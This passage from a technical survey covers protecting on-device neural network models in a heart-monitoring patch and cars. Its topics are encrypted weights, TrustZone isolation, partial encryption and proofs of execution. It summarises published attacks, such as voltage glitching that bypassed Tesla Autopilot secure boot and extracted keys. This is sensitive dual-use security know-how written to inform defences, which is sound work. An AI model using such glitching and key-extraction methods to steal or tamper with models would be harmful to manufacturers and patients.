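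Another limit affects layers that the accelerator can't run. The main processor has to compute these but can't decrypt their weights, so the accelerator writes the decrypted weights to an area of working memory, which takes up extra space. STMicroelectronics' statement that decrypted data never leaves the accelerator can therefore be true only of layers that run entirely inside it. To keep all its weights hidden, a manufacturer would need to choose a network that runs entirely on the accelerator or separately protect the memory that holds the decrypted weights.

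The key also passes through software. ST's example program for the accelerator handles the key as ordinary numbers and writes it to the accelerator's settings, so an attacker who takes control of that program could read it. By contrast, the STM32N6's two general encryption units receive hidden keys through private connections.

Neither ST's article nor the manual's chapters on system security and the accelerator describe an authentication tag, an extra value that would let the accelerator detect altered weights. The chapters name Keccak-p[200], a small relative of the function behind the SHA-3 hash standard, as the basis of the cipher, but don't explain what happens when someone changes the encrypted data. A manufacturer should add its own signature or message authentication code (MAC) over the weights rather than rely on the accelerator to detect tampering.

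### Read-out protection and voltage glitches

A chip with internal flash can also keep attackers from reading the memory. According to Huckelberry and colleagues, at the highest level of ST's read-out protection, debugging tools can't access flash, working memory or the protection settings, but the device can still install updates. A related setting makes part of the flash execute-only, so the processor can run the code there but nothing can read it as data. Execute-only memory doesn't suit an ordinary model file, because the interpreter has to read the weights as data.

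Read-out protection blocks the debugging tool but not the device's own software, so it would not have stopped the software flaw from exposing the digit classifier on X-HEEP.

Voltage glitches are a more direct threat. A brief drop in supply voltage while the chip is reading its protection setting or acting on it can make the chip misread the setting or skip the check. Christian Werling, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, described the effect on another chip in Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

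Fault injection has exposed protected code on large chips too. Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes how a researcher used it on a development board to read the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor for headsets and cars. The code contained a flaw that let the researcher take full control of the chip over USB. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, and NVIDIA can't patch it because the ROM can't be changed. Attackers can exploit it on other devices without fault injection.

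Microcontrollers have not done much better. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi publicly challenged hackers to break the secure boot of its new RP2350. Hackers had found five attacks by January 2025, according to a conference programme on Calendify. These cases show that the protections can fail, but not how often, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

The best-documented case for vehicles is an attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer by Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin and the independent researcher Oleg Drokin. They used a voltage glitch to gain root access, the highest level of control over the operating system. They presented the attack in December 2023 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, in Hamburg.

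Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* reports that this access let the researchers extract arbitrary code, user data and several cryptographic keys, including a device-specific key that identifies the device to Tesla's servers. Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress* reports that they recovered a deleted video of the previous driver and found a hidden mode for hands-free driving.

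The tools cost about €600, according to the same report, which cites the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The circuit board came from a scrapped car. The price doesn't include the researchers' time or their experience with similar attacks. The researchers told the magazine that other drivers had no reason to worry, because an attacker would have to remove the computer and put it back together with the glitching equipment. An attack on someone else's car is therefore unlikely, but a competitor who wants the software needs only one board.

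In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe their later attack on the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. For secure boot, the chip contains a hash of Tesla's root certificate, the file with the public key on which all later signature checks depend. At start-up, the chip loads the certificate from flash and checks it against the hash. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and disturbed the voltage during this check. Once the chip had accepted the false certificate, it also accepted software they had signed.

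They did not need Tesla's private key, which contradicts Huckelberry and colleagues' view that secure boot and write protection could fail only if someone exposed the keys. However, their survey also mentions faults that bypass secure boot.

Kühnapfel and colleagues found suitable settings by trial and error, then tested the glitch on a single chip. It worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. At 33 attempts a second, that is about one success every six seconds. The researchers had to remove more components than on the older computer, but the attack was otherwise mostly the same, and they found no new countermeasures.

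Older Autopilot computers have become more vulnerable since 2023. A researcher presented a flaw in the Tegra X2's boot ROM at the Chaos Computer Club's 2025 congress, and the club notes that it can also be exploited on Autopilot 2 and 2.5.

The newer Autopilot computer also encrypts its model weights. It downloads them in encrypted form, and Tesla's server sends the decryption key in a signed message that only that computer can open. The computer encrypts the key again with a secret from its own chip before storing it. The decrypted weights never leave protected memory in the neural accelerator.

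Even so, Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight decryption key among the items an attacker can extract, because it appears unencrypted in the memory of one of the computer's processors. The chip's root key and main encryption key seem to be safe. The researchers recommend using key slots whenever possible. Software can't read these slots, which are inside the encryption hardware.

An attacker with the weight key and the downloaded file could presumably decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The slides describe the attack as a threat to the weights but don't report that anyone decrypted them.

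Strong protection also has a drawback for the public. The researchers argue that Tesla's security, which keeps competitors from the code and models, also keeps independent experts from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. A manufacturer could reduce this conflict by giving investigators access to the recordings without revealing the model.

### "The model is encrypted, so it is safe"

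This claim also assumes, among other things, that encryption covers everything that matters. Encryption on the STM32N6 is nearly enough to prevent theft but not enough to protect patients, because it covers the model's weights but not its structure, and the alarm threshold and preprocessing code are part of the application.

The key also has to stay secret. STMicroelectronics' example project uses a fixed key that the company prints in a public article, so if a manufacturer forgot to replace it, anyone could decrypt the weights. A software fault can also make encryption ineffective. In November 2025, STMicroelectronics' *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6* (2025) disclosed that faulty driver software had set the key for the chip's general memory encryption to zero. The fault did not affect the accelerator's own cipher, but a developer who had switched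 on memory encryption would have had no obvious sign that it was ineffective. Tesla's design avoided both mistakes, but an attacker could still get the key with a voltage glitch.

An attacker must also have no access to an unencrypted copy of the model. STMicroelectronics' encryption tool sends the unencrypted weights to a development board and keeps the original file on the developer's computer. One procedure that the company describes also briefly puts the unencrypted weights in external flash. A manufacturer that knows about these copies can control them with careful factory procedures.

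An attacker may also copy a model without reading the file. Encrypting the file doesn't stop an attacker from imitating the model using its answers to queries, or from measuring power use during the multiplication, which happens after decryption.

Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from changing the stored model. Without reading the weights, an attacker can overwrite them with random data, restore an older encrypted file or, in some cipher modes, flip a chosen bit. To refuse such files, the device needs a signature or MAC together with a version counter.

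Finally, an intact and secret model can still contain a supplier's backdoor or make ordinary mistakes.

The claim does hold against a thief who removes the memory chip from an STM32N6 device but doesn't have the key. That protection is worth a few clock cycles in a product with external flash. But if the patch's developers have time for only one protection before release, they should sign the weights, preprocessing code and threshold together, because the patient's safety depends more on their integrity than on their secrecy.

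## Isolating the model while it runs

A processor can't multiply by an encrypted weight, so a device with an encrypted model has to decrypt the weights before or during each inference. In most designs the decrypted weights are then held in working memory, where any other code with access can copy or change them.

The main concern for the patch is a remote attacker who has found a flaw in the Bluetooth code. The patch needs that code, so the chip has to run both the code and the model while keeping them isolated from each other.

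### From memory protection to TrustZone-M

A memory protection unit, which the X-HEEP chip lacked, checks every memory access against a short list of address ranges and permissions. Privileged code, usually the operating system, writes the list. The patch's operating system could let the Bluetooth code use its own message buffer but not the model. But an attacker who takes over any privileged code can rewrite the list, and a lot of code on small devices tends to run with privileges.

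TrustZone-M adds a division that even the operating system can't change, splitting the chip into a Secure World for critical code and a Normal World for everything else. Two units decide which addresses belong to which world (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., *VECODI*, 2026). The chip maker fixes one when designing the chip. Secure World code programs the other at start-up and can change it later. An address is Secure if either unit marks it as Secure. Normal World code can access only Normal World memory, while Secure World code can access memory in both worlds.

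Normal World code also has to enter Secure code through entry points in a specially marked region. To classify a heartbeat, the patch's application calls an entry point and passes the address of the heartbeat data. The processor switches to the Secure World, where the Secure function runs and returns a label. Before reading the data, the function has to check the address. Otherwise, an attacker could pass the address of a secret key and have the function process the key as if it were a heartbeat.

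A direct memory access (DMA) controller copies data between memory and peripherals without going through the processor, so it must also keep the Secure World and the Normal World separate. The controller on Kiri and colleagues' test board does this. Developers can also assign whole peripherals to the Secure World. In the patch, assigning it the circuit that reads the electrodes would prevent an attacker in the Normal World from feeding the model a false heartbeat.

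### Inside, outside or split

A developer can run the model entirely in the Normal World, entirely in the Secure World, or partly in each.

| Design | What an attacker in the Normal World can read | Secure working memory for weights | Inference code in the Secure World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside | The whole model | None | None |
| Everything inside | Only the answers | The whole model, if the device decrypts it there | All of it |
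| Split | The layers outside | The hidden layers only | Enough to run the hidden layers |

Memory is the first obstacle to putting the whole model in the Secure World. Kiri and colleagues used a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board with 64 KB of working memory in the Secure World and 192 KB in the Normal World. Their image network took up 76.4 KB, about 12 KB more than the Secure World had, before counting its intermediate values. They couldn't run this design, so they estimated its speed by running the model in the Normal World. Hiding only the last three layers reduced the secret part to 38.6 KB.

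The network failed to fit because the design decrypts all the weights into working memory. A chip with enough internal flash can avoid this by assigning part of the flash to the Secure World and reading the weights directly from there. Only the intermediate values then need Secure working memory. The patch would need about 180 KB of Secure flash for the heartbeat network. The weights would be unencrypted in flash, though, so read-out protection would have to stop debugging tools from reading them.

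The other obstacle is the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the code and hardware that must be free of exploitable flaws for a protection to hold. With the whole inference program in the Secure World, Kiri and colleagues counted 34,865 lines of code there, most of them from CMSIS-NN, a library of neural network routines. Their own system, VECODI, keeps the library out of the Secure World and needs only 1,523 lines there. At an invented rate of one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines, the large version would contain three or four flaws and the small one probably none. The real rate may be lower for code that only multiplies numbers than for code that interprets messages.

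A flaw in the library matters because the Secure World usually also holds the device's keys and the code that checks updates. The library processes outside data, such as sensor readings. If a malformed input caused a buffer overflow, the attacker's instructions would run with Secure World rights and could read the keys or make the device accept any update. Hiding the model this way would then have given the attacker control of the whole patch, which is far worse for the patient than a stolen model.

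Developers can reduce this danger by dividing the Secure World itself. *SecureQNN* (Costa, Gomes and colleagues, 2023) describes Trusted Firmware-M, open-source software that sets up TrustZone-M and can use a second memory protection unit to separate the programs inside the Secure World. With that separation, a flaw in the inference library would not automatically expose the keys. The patch's simple fallback rule is a better candidate for the Secure World than the network, because it adds far less code.

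### STML: moving memory between the worlds

An early attempt to run complete tinyML models in the Secure World was STML, which Wang, Wu and colleagues presented in *IP Protection in TinyML* (2023). They used an STM32L562E-DK board with a Cortex-M33 processor, 512 KB of flash, 256 KB of working memory and an SD card. They tested seven benchmark models:

| Task | Model | Flash | Working memory | Time per inference |
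|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | DS-CNN | 145 KB | 31 KB | 81 ms |
| Spoken keywords | MicroNet | 193 KB | 70 KB | 233 ms |
| Anomaly detection | Autoencoder | 329 KB | 11 KB | 8 ms |
| Anomaly detection | MicroNet | 328 KB | 120 KB | 446 ms |
| Person detection | MobileNet | 420 KB | 109 KB | 257 ms |
| Person detection | MicroNet | 364 KB | 78 KB | 146 ms |
| Photo classification | ResNet-8 | 187 KB | 62 KB | 373 ms |

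These figures are for running without protection and with the whole chip available. The autoencoder is the same type of network as the one in the patch, and it needs very little working memory despite its size in flash. That supports keeping the patch's weights in Secure flash.

Each time the processor switches worlds, STML reassigns working memory to whichever world needs it and moves data that no longer fits to the SD card. It encrypts any Secure World data before moving it. It also runs the network one layer at a time, so only a few layers' weights have to be in working memory at once.

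Loading weights from the card is slow, so STML keeps as many as possible in internal flash. It chooses a set of layers to

maximise Σ size of chosen layers, while Σ size of chosen layers + size of Secure code ≤ free flash

Suppose 200 KB are left after the code, and the layers take up 120, 90, 70 and 40 KB. Starting with the largest layer fits the 120 and 70 KB layers, which use 190 KB and leave two layers to load from the card. Choosing the 90, 70 and 40 KB layers instead uses all 200 KB and leaves only one to load.

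When a model fitted in the Secure World, protection added an average of 0.0026% to its running time. When it didn't fit and each world got half the memory, the average overhead was 15%, mainly because of moving data to and from the card and encrypting it.

The paper's main result is that STML cuts the overhead by 40% compared with the researchers' own unoptimised protection, not with an unprotected device. Much of this gain has little to do with security. STML replaces some layers with less demanding ones and can shrink the network and its input, as long as a retrained version still meets the benchmark's accuracy target. Inference time fell by 42%, the time spent moving memory by 35% and encryption time by 22%. An unprotected device could use the same faster network, so the 40% overstates the improvement in the protection.

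The changes to the network would also require the manufacturer of a medical device to test the new version clinically. The other tasks in the experiment had priority over the model and could interrupt it, so inference took longer as the researchers added tasks. A manufacturer would need to know the longest possible delay, which can't be determined from averages.

### Hiding only the layers that matter

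If a whole model is too large for the Secure World, the developer can hide part of it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A few layers carry most of the model's value.
2. Without those layers, the rest is useless.
3. An attacker can't rebuild the missing layers for less than the cost of a new model.

An early example is *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (2019), which put the last layers of an image network into TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 3. The protected area had 16 MB of memory, which would be a lot for a microcontroller.

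Costa and colleagues brought the idea to microcontrollers and 8-bit networks with SecureQNN. Their method tests the third premise directly. It hides the last layer, leaves the others as they are, and trains a replacement until the rebuilt network is as accurate as the original. It repeats this with the last two layers, then the last three, until rebuilding takes at least as many training rounds as training the whole network from scratch. It then assigns those layers to the Secure World. The simulated attacker knows the network's structure and training settings but has to find their own data.

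Hiding the last layers is practical because they are often smaller than the earlier ones, according to Costa and colleagues, and because the processor then has to enter the Secure World only once per inference. Kiri and colleagues followed a 2025 version of SecureQNN in hiding the last three layers. They credit SecureQNN with low memory use and little delay, but note that it still puts inference code in the Secure World. In their own test, the last three layers made up half the network, so the hidden part isn't always small.

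Other methods hide much less of the model. *SelTZ* (2024) protects only the most sensitive data within each layer. *DistShield* (2026) reports that protecting 0.013% of the parameters reduced the accuracy of model-stealing attacks by a factor of ten and added 11% to the computing time in the protected environment. In the heartbeat network, 0.013% would be 23 parameters. An attacker who knew which 23 were missing could probably estimate them from a modest set of labelled heartbeats, so the method would also have to hide their positions.

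SecureQNN's measure of effort also suits large models better than small ones. Training a network with 177,000 parameters takes little computing time, even if it needs many rounds. Collecting the data is the expensive part, and some heart rhythm data is free to download. The first premise is also doubtful for the patch. It comes from classifiers, whose last layers turn general features into a decision, but the patch's network is an autoencoder, whose last layers rebuild the heartbeat.

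### Attackers who start from a public model

Developers often build an image network by downloading a public one that already recognises edges, textures and shapes, then adapting it to their own task. An attacker can download the same public network, combine it with the victim's visible layers, and train only what is still missing. Replacing the hidden layers therefore costs the attacker far less than the developer spent on them.

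This greatly weakens the third premise. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues used public models and similar data to successfully attack designs that hid the first, middle or last layers, or only certain operations. Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that the whole model should run in a protected environment. The simulated power-measurement attack described earlier also supports this conclusion, since an attacker who had recovered some of a network's layers needed less data to retrain the rest.

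TEESlice is a response to this attack. According to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), it trains the model so that the parameters left outside the protected environment reveal nothing private. An attacker who sees them should gain little beyond what is already public. However, the developer has to modify the model. Kiri and colleagues also point out that TEESlice spreads the secret parts over many layers, so the processor has to keep switching between worlds. On a microcontroller, those switches could take up a substantial part of the running time.

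The threat is greater for the car than for the patch, because many public image networks do something close to what the car's perception model does. The patch's heartbeat network is small and unusual enough that starting from a public model may not help an attacker much.

Hiding some of a model's layers leaves a safety problem even if those layers stay completely secret. The visible layers run in the Normal World, and an attacker who controls that world can change them. If the attacker set the first layer's weights to zero, the hidden layers would still compute correctly, but they would receive the same useless input for every heartbeat. To protect the patient, the device has to prevent attackers from writing to any layer, including those it lets them read.

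### Compression changes what is safe to reveal

Models for small devices have usually been compressed, and compression can upset a choice of which weights to hide. Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *TT-SEAL*, studied this for tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large table of weights with several small ones called cores:

W(i₁, i₂, i₃, i₄) ≈ G₁[i₁] × G₂[i₂] × G₃[i₃] × G₄[i₄]

Each entry G[i] is a small matrix, and multiplying four of them gives one weight. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and filters of 3 by 3 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights. If the inner dimension of the matrices is 8, the four cores contain 512 + 4,096 + 192 + 24 = 4,824 numbers, about 13% as many. Each of the 24 numbers in the last core affects a third of the layer's weights.

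The researchers first applied an older rule for partial encryption, which ranks weights by size, to ResNet-18. They measured how accurate a substitute an attacker could train from the unencrypted weights and the model's outputs. Encrypting about half the weights protected the ordinary network as well as encrypting all of them, but encrypting more than 90% wasn't enough for the compressed network. Min and colleagues explain that an ordinary network contains a lot of repetition, so an unencrypted weight often reveals little. Compression removes the repetition, so each unencrypted weight reveals more.

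The same concentration can help the defender. TT-SEAL estimates how strongly each core affects the network's output and errors. It then finds the smallest set of cores to encrypt so that the attacker's substitute model is within three percentage points of the accuracy it would have under full encryption. This required encrypting 4.9% of the parameters in ResNet-18, 6.5% in VGG-16 and 15.9% in MobileNetV2. When all of ResNet-18's convolutional layers were visible, adversarial examples with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel fooled the original model 98.8% of the time. With 4.9% of the parameters encrypted, they fooled it 13.8% of the time, the same as with full encryption.

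Compression makes an earlier choice of which weights to encrypt unsafe, but it doesn't rule out partial encryption. The attacker in these tests filled in the encrypted parts with random numbers before training. An attacker with a public pre-trained model would start with an advantage, and the results don't show how well TT-SEAL would resist that attack. Min and colleagues also didn't study 8-bit quantisation, which makes each weight coarser but keeps the same number of them, so it may not concentrate information in the same way. A developer who compresses a model by any method should repeat the test on the compressed version.

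The main reason to encrypt only part of a model is speed. On the researchers' test processor, decrypting all of ResNet-18 took 58% of inference time, and TT-SEAL reduced that share to 2.8%. The STM32N6's accelerator decrypts weights with a delay of a few clock cycles, so on a chip like this a developer would gain little from leaving any weights unencrypted.

### Larger processors in vehicles

The processors in phones and vehicle computers have a different version of TrustZone, with similar limits on a larger scale. Its Secure World typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to the accelerator that runs neural networks, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A driving model that needs 20 GB or more can't run there.

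Wang and colleagues tried to remove both limits with TZ-LLM, which protects language models on a Rockchip processor. Permanently reserving 8 GB for the Secure World would leave too little memory for other programs on a phone. If the system instead claimed the memory and loaded the model only when needed, the user would wait up to 11.6 seconds longer for the first word. To shorten this wait, TZ-LLM starts computing with the first layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones. It also shares the accelerator between the worlds. The ordinary driver, about 60,000 lines of code, stays in the Normal World and handles scheduling and power, while a Secure driver of about 1,000 lines starts the protected computations.

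TZ-LLM took 5 to 28% longer to produce the first word than an unprotected version that used the same loading method, and was 1 to 5% slower after that. A car's perception model runs continuously, so its manufacturer could reserve the memory permanently and avoid the loading delay. Switching the hardware accelerator matters more, because handing it over between two complete device drivers took 32 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 metres a second travels about a metre.

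ASGARD uses virtualisation instead. A hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating systems, divides the computer into virtual machines and controls which physical memory each can reach. ASGARD puts the model in its own virtual machine and gives that machine direct access to the accelerator. A second translation unit checks the accelerator's memory accesses, so other software can't use the accelerator to read the model. The manufacturer can keep its existing accelerator software, which wouldn't run in TrustZone's Secure World without major changes.

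Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on a Rockchip processor with an integrated accelerator. They cut the virtual machine's software to 17.4 MB, which is still a lot of code to trust. The main source of delay was the accelerator interrupting whenever it reached an operation it couldn't perform, because each interrupt returned control to the untrusted side. By rearranging the computation, they reduced these handovers from 13 to 2 for an object detector. In this case, which was their best, the protected detector ran 1.4% faster than the unprotected one, which is effectively no difference.

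Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture builds a similar separation into the hardware. It adds protected virtual machines, called realms, and checks every memory access against the world it comes from. The hypervisor allocates memory and processor time to a realm but can't read its contents, and the realm and the Secure World can't read each other's memory either. A manufacturer can ask for a signed report of a realm's initial contents before sending it a model.

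Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models of 9 MB to 1.2 GB in realms and counted 17 to 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. They used Arm's simulator because no suitable hardware existed when they wrote. The simulator doesn't reproduce caches or memory delays accurately, so the instruction counts don't measure running time. The models also ran without an accelerator, since support for assigning one to a realm was still planned. Hiding the weights in a realm reduced the success rate of an attack that tries to find out who was in the training data by an average of 8.3 percentage points.

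| System | What separates the model | Accelerator | Cost compared with no protection | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | TrustZone | Shared between the worlds | 5–28% longer to the first word, then 1–5% slower | Rockchip processor |
| ASGARD | Hypervisor | Assigned to the model's virtual machine | About zero in the best case | Rockchip processor |
| Realms | Hardware checks and a small realm manager | Planned | 17–22% more instructions | Simulator |

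None of these tests used a vehicle computer or a driving model. ASGARD looks closest to practical use in a car because it runs on existing processors with an accelerator. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) notes that small embedded processors don't include realms, so the patch can't use them.

All three systems protect secrecy better than availability. In ASGARD, the untrusted side can take memory back from the model at any time, though the hypervisor erases it first. A realm is not guaranteed processor time, and TZ-LLM leaves accelerator scheduling to the Normal World. An attacker who controls the car's main operating system could therefore stop the perception model without being able to read it. Even perfect isolation would also not keep a false camera image from reaching the model, as Abdollahi and colleagues warn for autonomous driving, so the car still needs its separate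 fallback.

### Glitching TrustZone-M

STML, VECODI, TZ-LLM, ASGARD and the realm experiment aren't meant to stop fault injection. VECODI's threat model includes an attacker who holds the device and copies its flash memory, but not one who disturbs the running chip. A laboratory with physical access to a patch can attack the hardware that enforces the separation.

TrustZone-M is vulnerable to faults because software sets up part of the division between the Secure and Normal Worlds every time the device starts. If a brief voltage drop makes the processor skip one of those instructions, memory that should be Secure could remain open to the Normal World. An attacker could then read the weights with ordinary code, without breaking any encryption. Developers can have the chip check its settings again, but that helps only if the attacker can't disrupt the second check too.

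Kiri and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi on using several glitches to defeat TrustZone-M's protections against glitching. A defence designed for a single fault is therefore not enough against a skilled laboratory.

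## Proving which model produced a result

Isolation protects a model inside the device, but the clinic sees only the messages the device sends. If a patch reports "no abnormal beats", malware in the Normal World could have written that message without running the model. The clinic therefore needs a way to verify where a result came from.

The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse.

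| Claim | Mechanism | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device loaded approved software at start-up | Secure boot | Someone changed the software afterwards |
| Approved software is installed now | Remote attestation | The result came from somewhere else |
| This program ran to completion and gave this output | Proof of execution | The program is flawed or its input was false |
| The output is correct | None of these | |

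Secure boot takes place entirely inside the device. Remote attestation gives an outsider signed evidence. The outsider, called the verifier, sends the device a random number, the challenge. The device's root of trust then computes

evidence = MAC(secret key, challenge ‖ program memory)

and the verifier compares it with the value that approved software would give. The challenge changes every time, so malware can't replay an old answer. The key has to be in storage that only the attestation code can read. Some methods do without a key and rely on exact timing instead, but *ASAP* (2022), a paper on proofs for very small chips, calls their assumptions about communication delays unrealistic for such devices.

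In a proof of execution, the root of trust signs a program's output together with the program's identity, but only if the program ran from its proper starting point to its end after the challenge arrived.

The patch could label a dangerous rhythm normal and still send a valid proof. The network may have made an ordinary mistake, as Nagarajan and Polachan's network did on 15% of abnormal beats. A supplier may have planted a backdoor before the manufacturer approved the file, or someone may have played a healthy heartbeat into the electrodes. In each case the approved program ran as proven, so only clinical testing and independent monitors can address the fourth claim.

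### VECODI step by step

Kiri and colleagues designed VECODI to provide proof of execution and keep a model's weights secret at the same time. For the patch, the manufacturer would provide the model, and the clinic would request inferences and check the results:

1. **Provisioning.** The manufacturer combines the sensor driver, the inference library and the code that connects them into one program. It encrypts the layers it wants to hide and installs everything in Normal World memory. The Secure World stores a hash of the program and model, the decryption key and the manufacturer's public key.
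2. **Authorisation.** The manufacturer signs a permission that names the clinic's public key, the model and the maximum number of inferences. The Secure World checks the signature and stores the permission.
3. **Inference.** At the start of a session, the Secure World checks the hash and decrypts the hidden layers. For each inference, the clinic signs a request with a higher number than the last one. If the signature, the number and the remaining allowance are all in order, the program reads the sensor and computes an answer.
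4. **Verification.** The Secure World signs the result. The clinic checks that the signature matches the program, model and request number it expected.

The inference program always runs outside the Secure World, with ordinary rights. Between inferences, the Secure World keeps the memory holding the program and its weights marked as Secure. Just before an inference, it turns off interrupts (signals that make a processor put its current work aside) and then marks the memory as Non-Secure so the program can run. Because interrupts are off and the chip has only one processor core, no other code can run until the program finishes. The Secure World then erases the program's temporary data and marks the memory as Secure again.

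A flaw in the inference library could still falsify a result or leak the weights, but it wouldn't expose the keys in the Secure World. The direct memory access controller is a possible gap because it bypasses the processor, and Kiri and colleagues' security argument covers its transfers only while the memory is marked Secure. Malware might schedule a transfer in advance to run during inference, so a developer should block these transfers before inference starts.

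### What the signature covers

In simplified form, the proof is

proof = Sign(device key, program ‖ request number ‖ model ‖ settings ‖ output ‖ manufacturer's public key)

The settings, such as preprocessing parameters, are public inputs. The proof covers the patch's alarm decision only if the developers have the proven program compare the reconstruction error with the alarm threshold. If the ordinary application makes the comparison, malware can raise the threshold and suppress every alarm while the proofs remain valid.

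The signature doesn't include the heartbeat recording. This protects the patient's privacy, because a verifier can check the result without seeing the recording. But if the patch attaches the raw signal to an alarm, a doctor can't tell from the proof whether the model analysed that signal. The developers could link the signal to the proof by including a hash of the recording in the program's output.

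The proof also has no timestamp. Malware could hold back a signed request for an hour and then run it, so the clinic should reject answers that take longer than expected.

### Measurements on a Cortex-M33

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI with their image network on a board with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 processor. They compared it with the design that keeps all the inference code in the Secure World, but had to estimate that design's speed in the Normal World.

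| Measurement | VECODI | Comparison design |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to the Secure World | 1,523 lines | 34,865 lines |
| One inference, without signing | 1,161.76 ms | 1,160.93 ms |
| Signing the result | 230.38 ms more | The same |
| Authorisation | 457.03 ms | Not reported |
| Preparing a session | 76.57 ms | Not reported |
| Ending a session | 2.64 ms | Not reported |

The 1,523 lines stay the same when a developer changes the network or the sensor. The count appears to leave out Trusted Firmware-M, which provides the cryptography.

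VECODI adds 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, to an inference compared with a design that also signs its results. Compared with a device that signs nothing, a proof adds at least 231 ms, about 20%.

The researchers also tried to read the hidden weights, overwrite the program, replay an old request, exceed the allowance and forge the link between a request and its model. VECODI blocked every attempt. They tested each type of attack once, which is a reasonable check of a prototype but not a search for flaws.

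Side channels, fault injection and denial of service are outside VECODI's threat model. An attacker can still measure power use during an inference. A voltage glitch could change the answer, and the Secure World would sign the wrong answer. Malware in the Normal World can block all inference by not passing on requests.

### More than a second without interrupts

A device normally uses interrupts to collect sensor readings, respond to its radio and switch between tasks. VECODI turns them off for the entire inference, up to 1.16 seconds on the test board. That measurement may include checking the signed request, which happens before VECODI turns interrupts off. Authorisation, which involves one similar check, took 457 ms, so interrupts may be off for closer to 0.7 seconds. In a second test, where the program also received its image from a camera, each inference took 1.43 seconds.

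Either delay would be unacceptable on a microcontroller that also controls a motor or a brake. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 35 metres in 1.16 seconds.

The patch's network is much faster, at 9 ms per inference, so losing interrupts for that long should do little harm. But on a processor like the test board's, checking a request would take about 457 ms and signing the answer another 230 ms, bringing the total to about 696 ms. The patch could then prove its results for at most 86 beats a minute, and would fall behind during the fast rhythms it is supposed to detect.

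Even short interruptions can disturb a device's clock. Small operating systems count time with a regular timer interrupt, the tick. If several ticks occur while interrupts are off, the chip remembers only one of them. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, give the average loss as

lost ticks = max(0, A ÷ T − 1)

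where A is the time without interrupts and T the time between ticks. With a tick every millisecond, the patch would lose an average of eight ticks during each 9 ms inference. At one beat a second, its clock would fall behind by 11.5 minutes a day and by 2.7 hours over two weeks. A doctor comparing the recording with the patient's diary would then look at the wrong part of it.

Joia Neto and colleagues measured how much time the clock loses during security operations on FreeRTOS and Zephyr, two common operating systems for small devices. The clock lost 202 to 238 ms when the device attested 256 KB of flash, and about 2.9 seconds when it installed a 128 KB update. In a motor-control experiment, a security service that blocked interrupts for only 0.2 ms in every 10 ms raised the mean error in the motor's speed from 1.07 to 4.11 radians per second, because the control program ran later and later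 without detecting the delay.

To fix this, the researchers had the Secure World count the ticks and update the operating system's clock and timers before handing back control. This kept the clock accurate to within one tick and needed 118 lines of code for FreeRTOS. However, the researchers point out that a task that had to run during the blocked period still runs late.

### When a limit on inferences stops the device

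VECODI counts inferences to make it harder to imitate a model through queries, but limiting inferences is dangerous in a heart monitor. A patch that runs one inference per heartbeat needs 86,400 a day at 60 beats a minute, or about 1.2 million in two weeks. A limit of 10,000 would end monitoring in under three hours. At 180 beats a minute, a full day's allowance would last only eight hours, so the patient would lose monitoring because of the illness being monitored. The Zio AT similarly stopped reporting after too many events.

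The limit would also give little protection. Huckelberry and colleagues imitated two image models with 50,000 queries each, which is less than one day's normal use of the patch. So any limit high enough for the patient is also high enough for an attacker whose requests the device accepts. Kiri and colleagues let the model provider choose the limit, but there may be no good choice for a device that runs continuously.

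The request numbers create another risk, because the Secure World accepts any number higher than the last and sets its counter to that number. A single request with a very high number could therefore use up the whole allowance. Only someone with the clinic's signing key could send such a request, but a programming mistake at the clinic would have the same effect.

A better design for the patch would limit the answers that leave the device, because an imitator needs those answers, while the patient needs the model to keep running. The patch could analyse every beat and send every necessary alarm, restricting only detailed results for individual beats. If the manufacturer does limit inferences, the patch should request a new allowance long before the old one runs out, and use of the simple fallback rule should never count towards the limit.

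A radio failure would also stop the analysis if the clinic had to sign a request for every heartbeat. The patch couldn't store a day's requests in advance, because 86,400 signatures of 64 bytes take up 5.5 MB, more than its flash can hold. Kiri and colleagues suggest letting one request cover several sensor readings, but in their design the program would collect those readings with interrupts off, so collecting a minute of heartbeats would block interrupts for a minute. The patch would need a single signed permission that covers a longer period and still lets interrupts through.

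### Proofs that allow interruptions

Kiri and colleagues mention *ASAP* as a possible extension. It lets the proven program use its own interrupts, for example, to receive heart samples, but still blocks interrupts that belong to other tasks.

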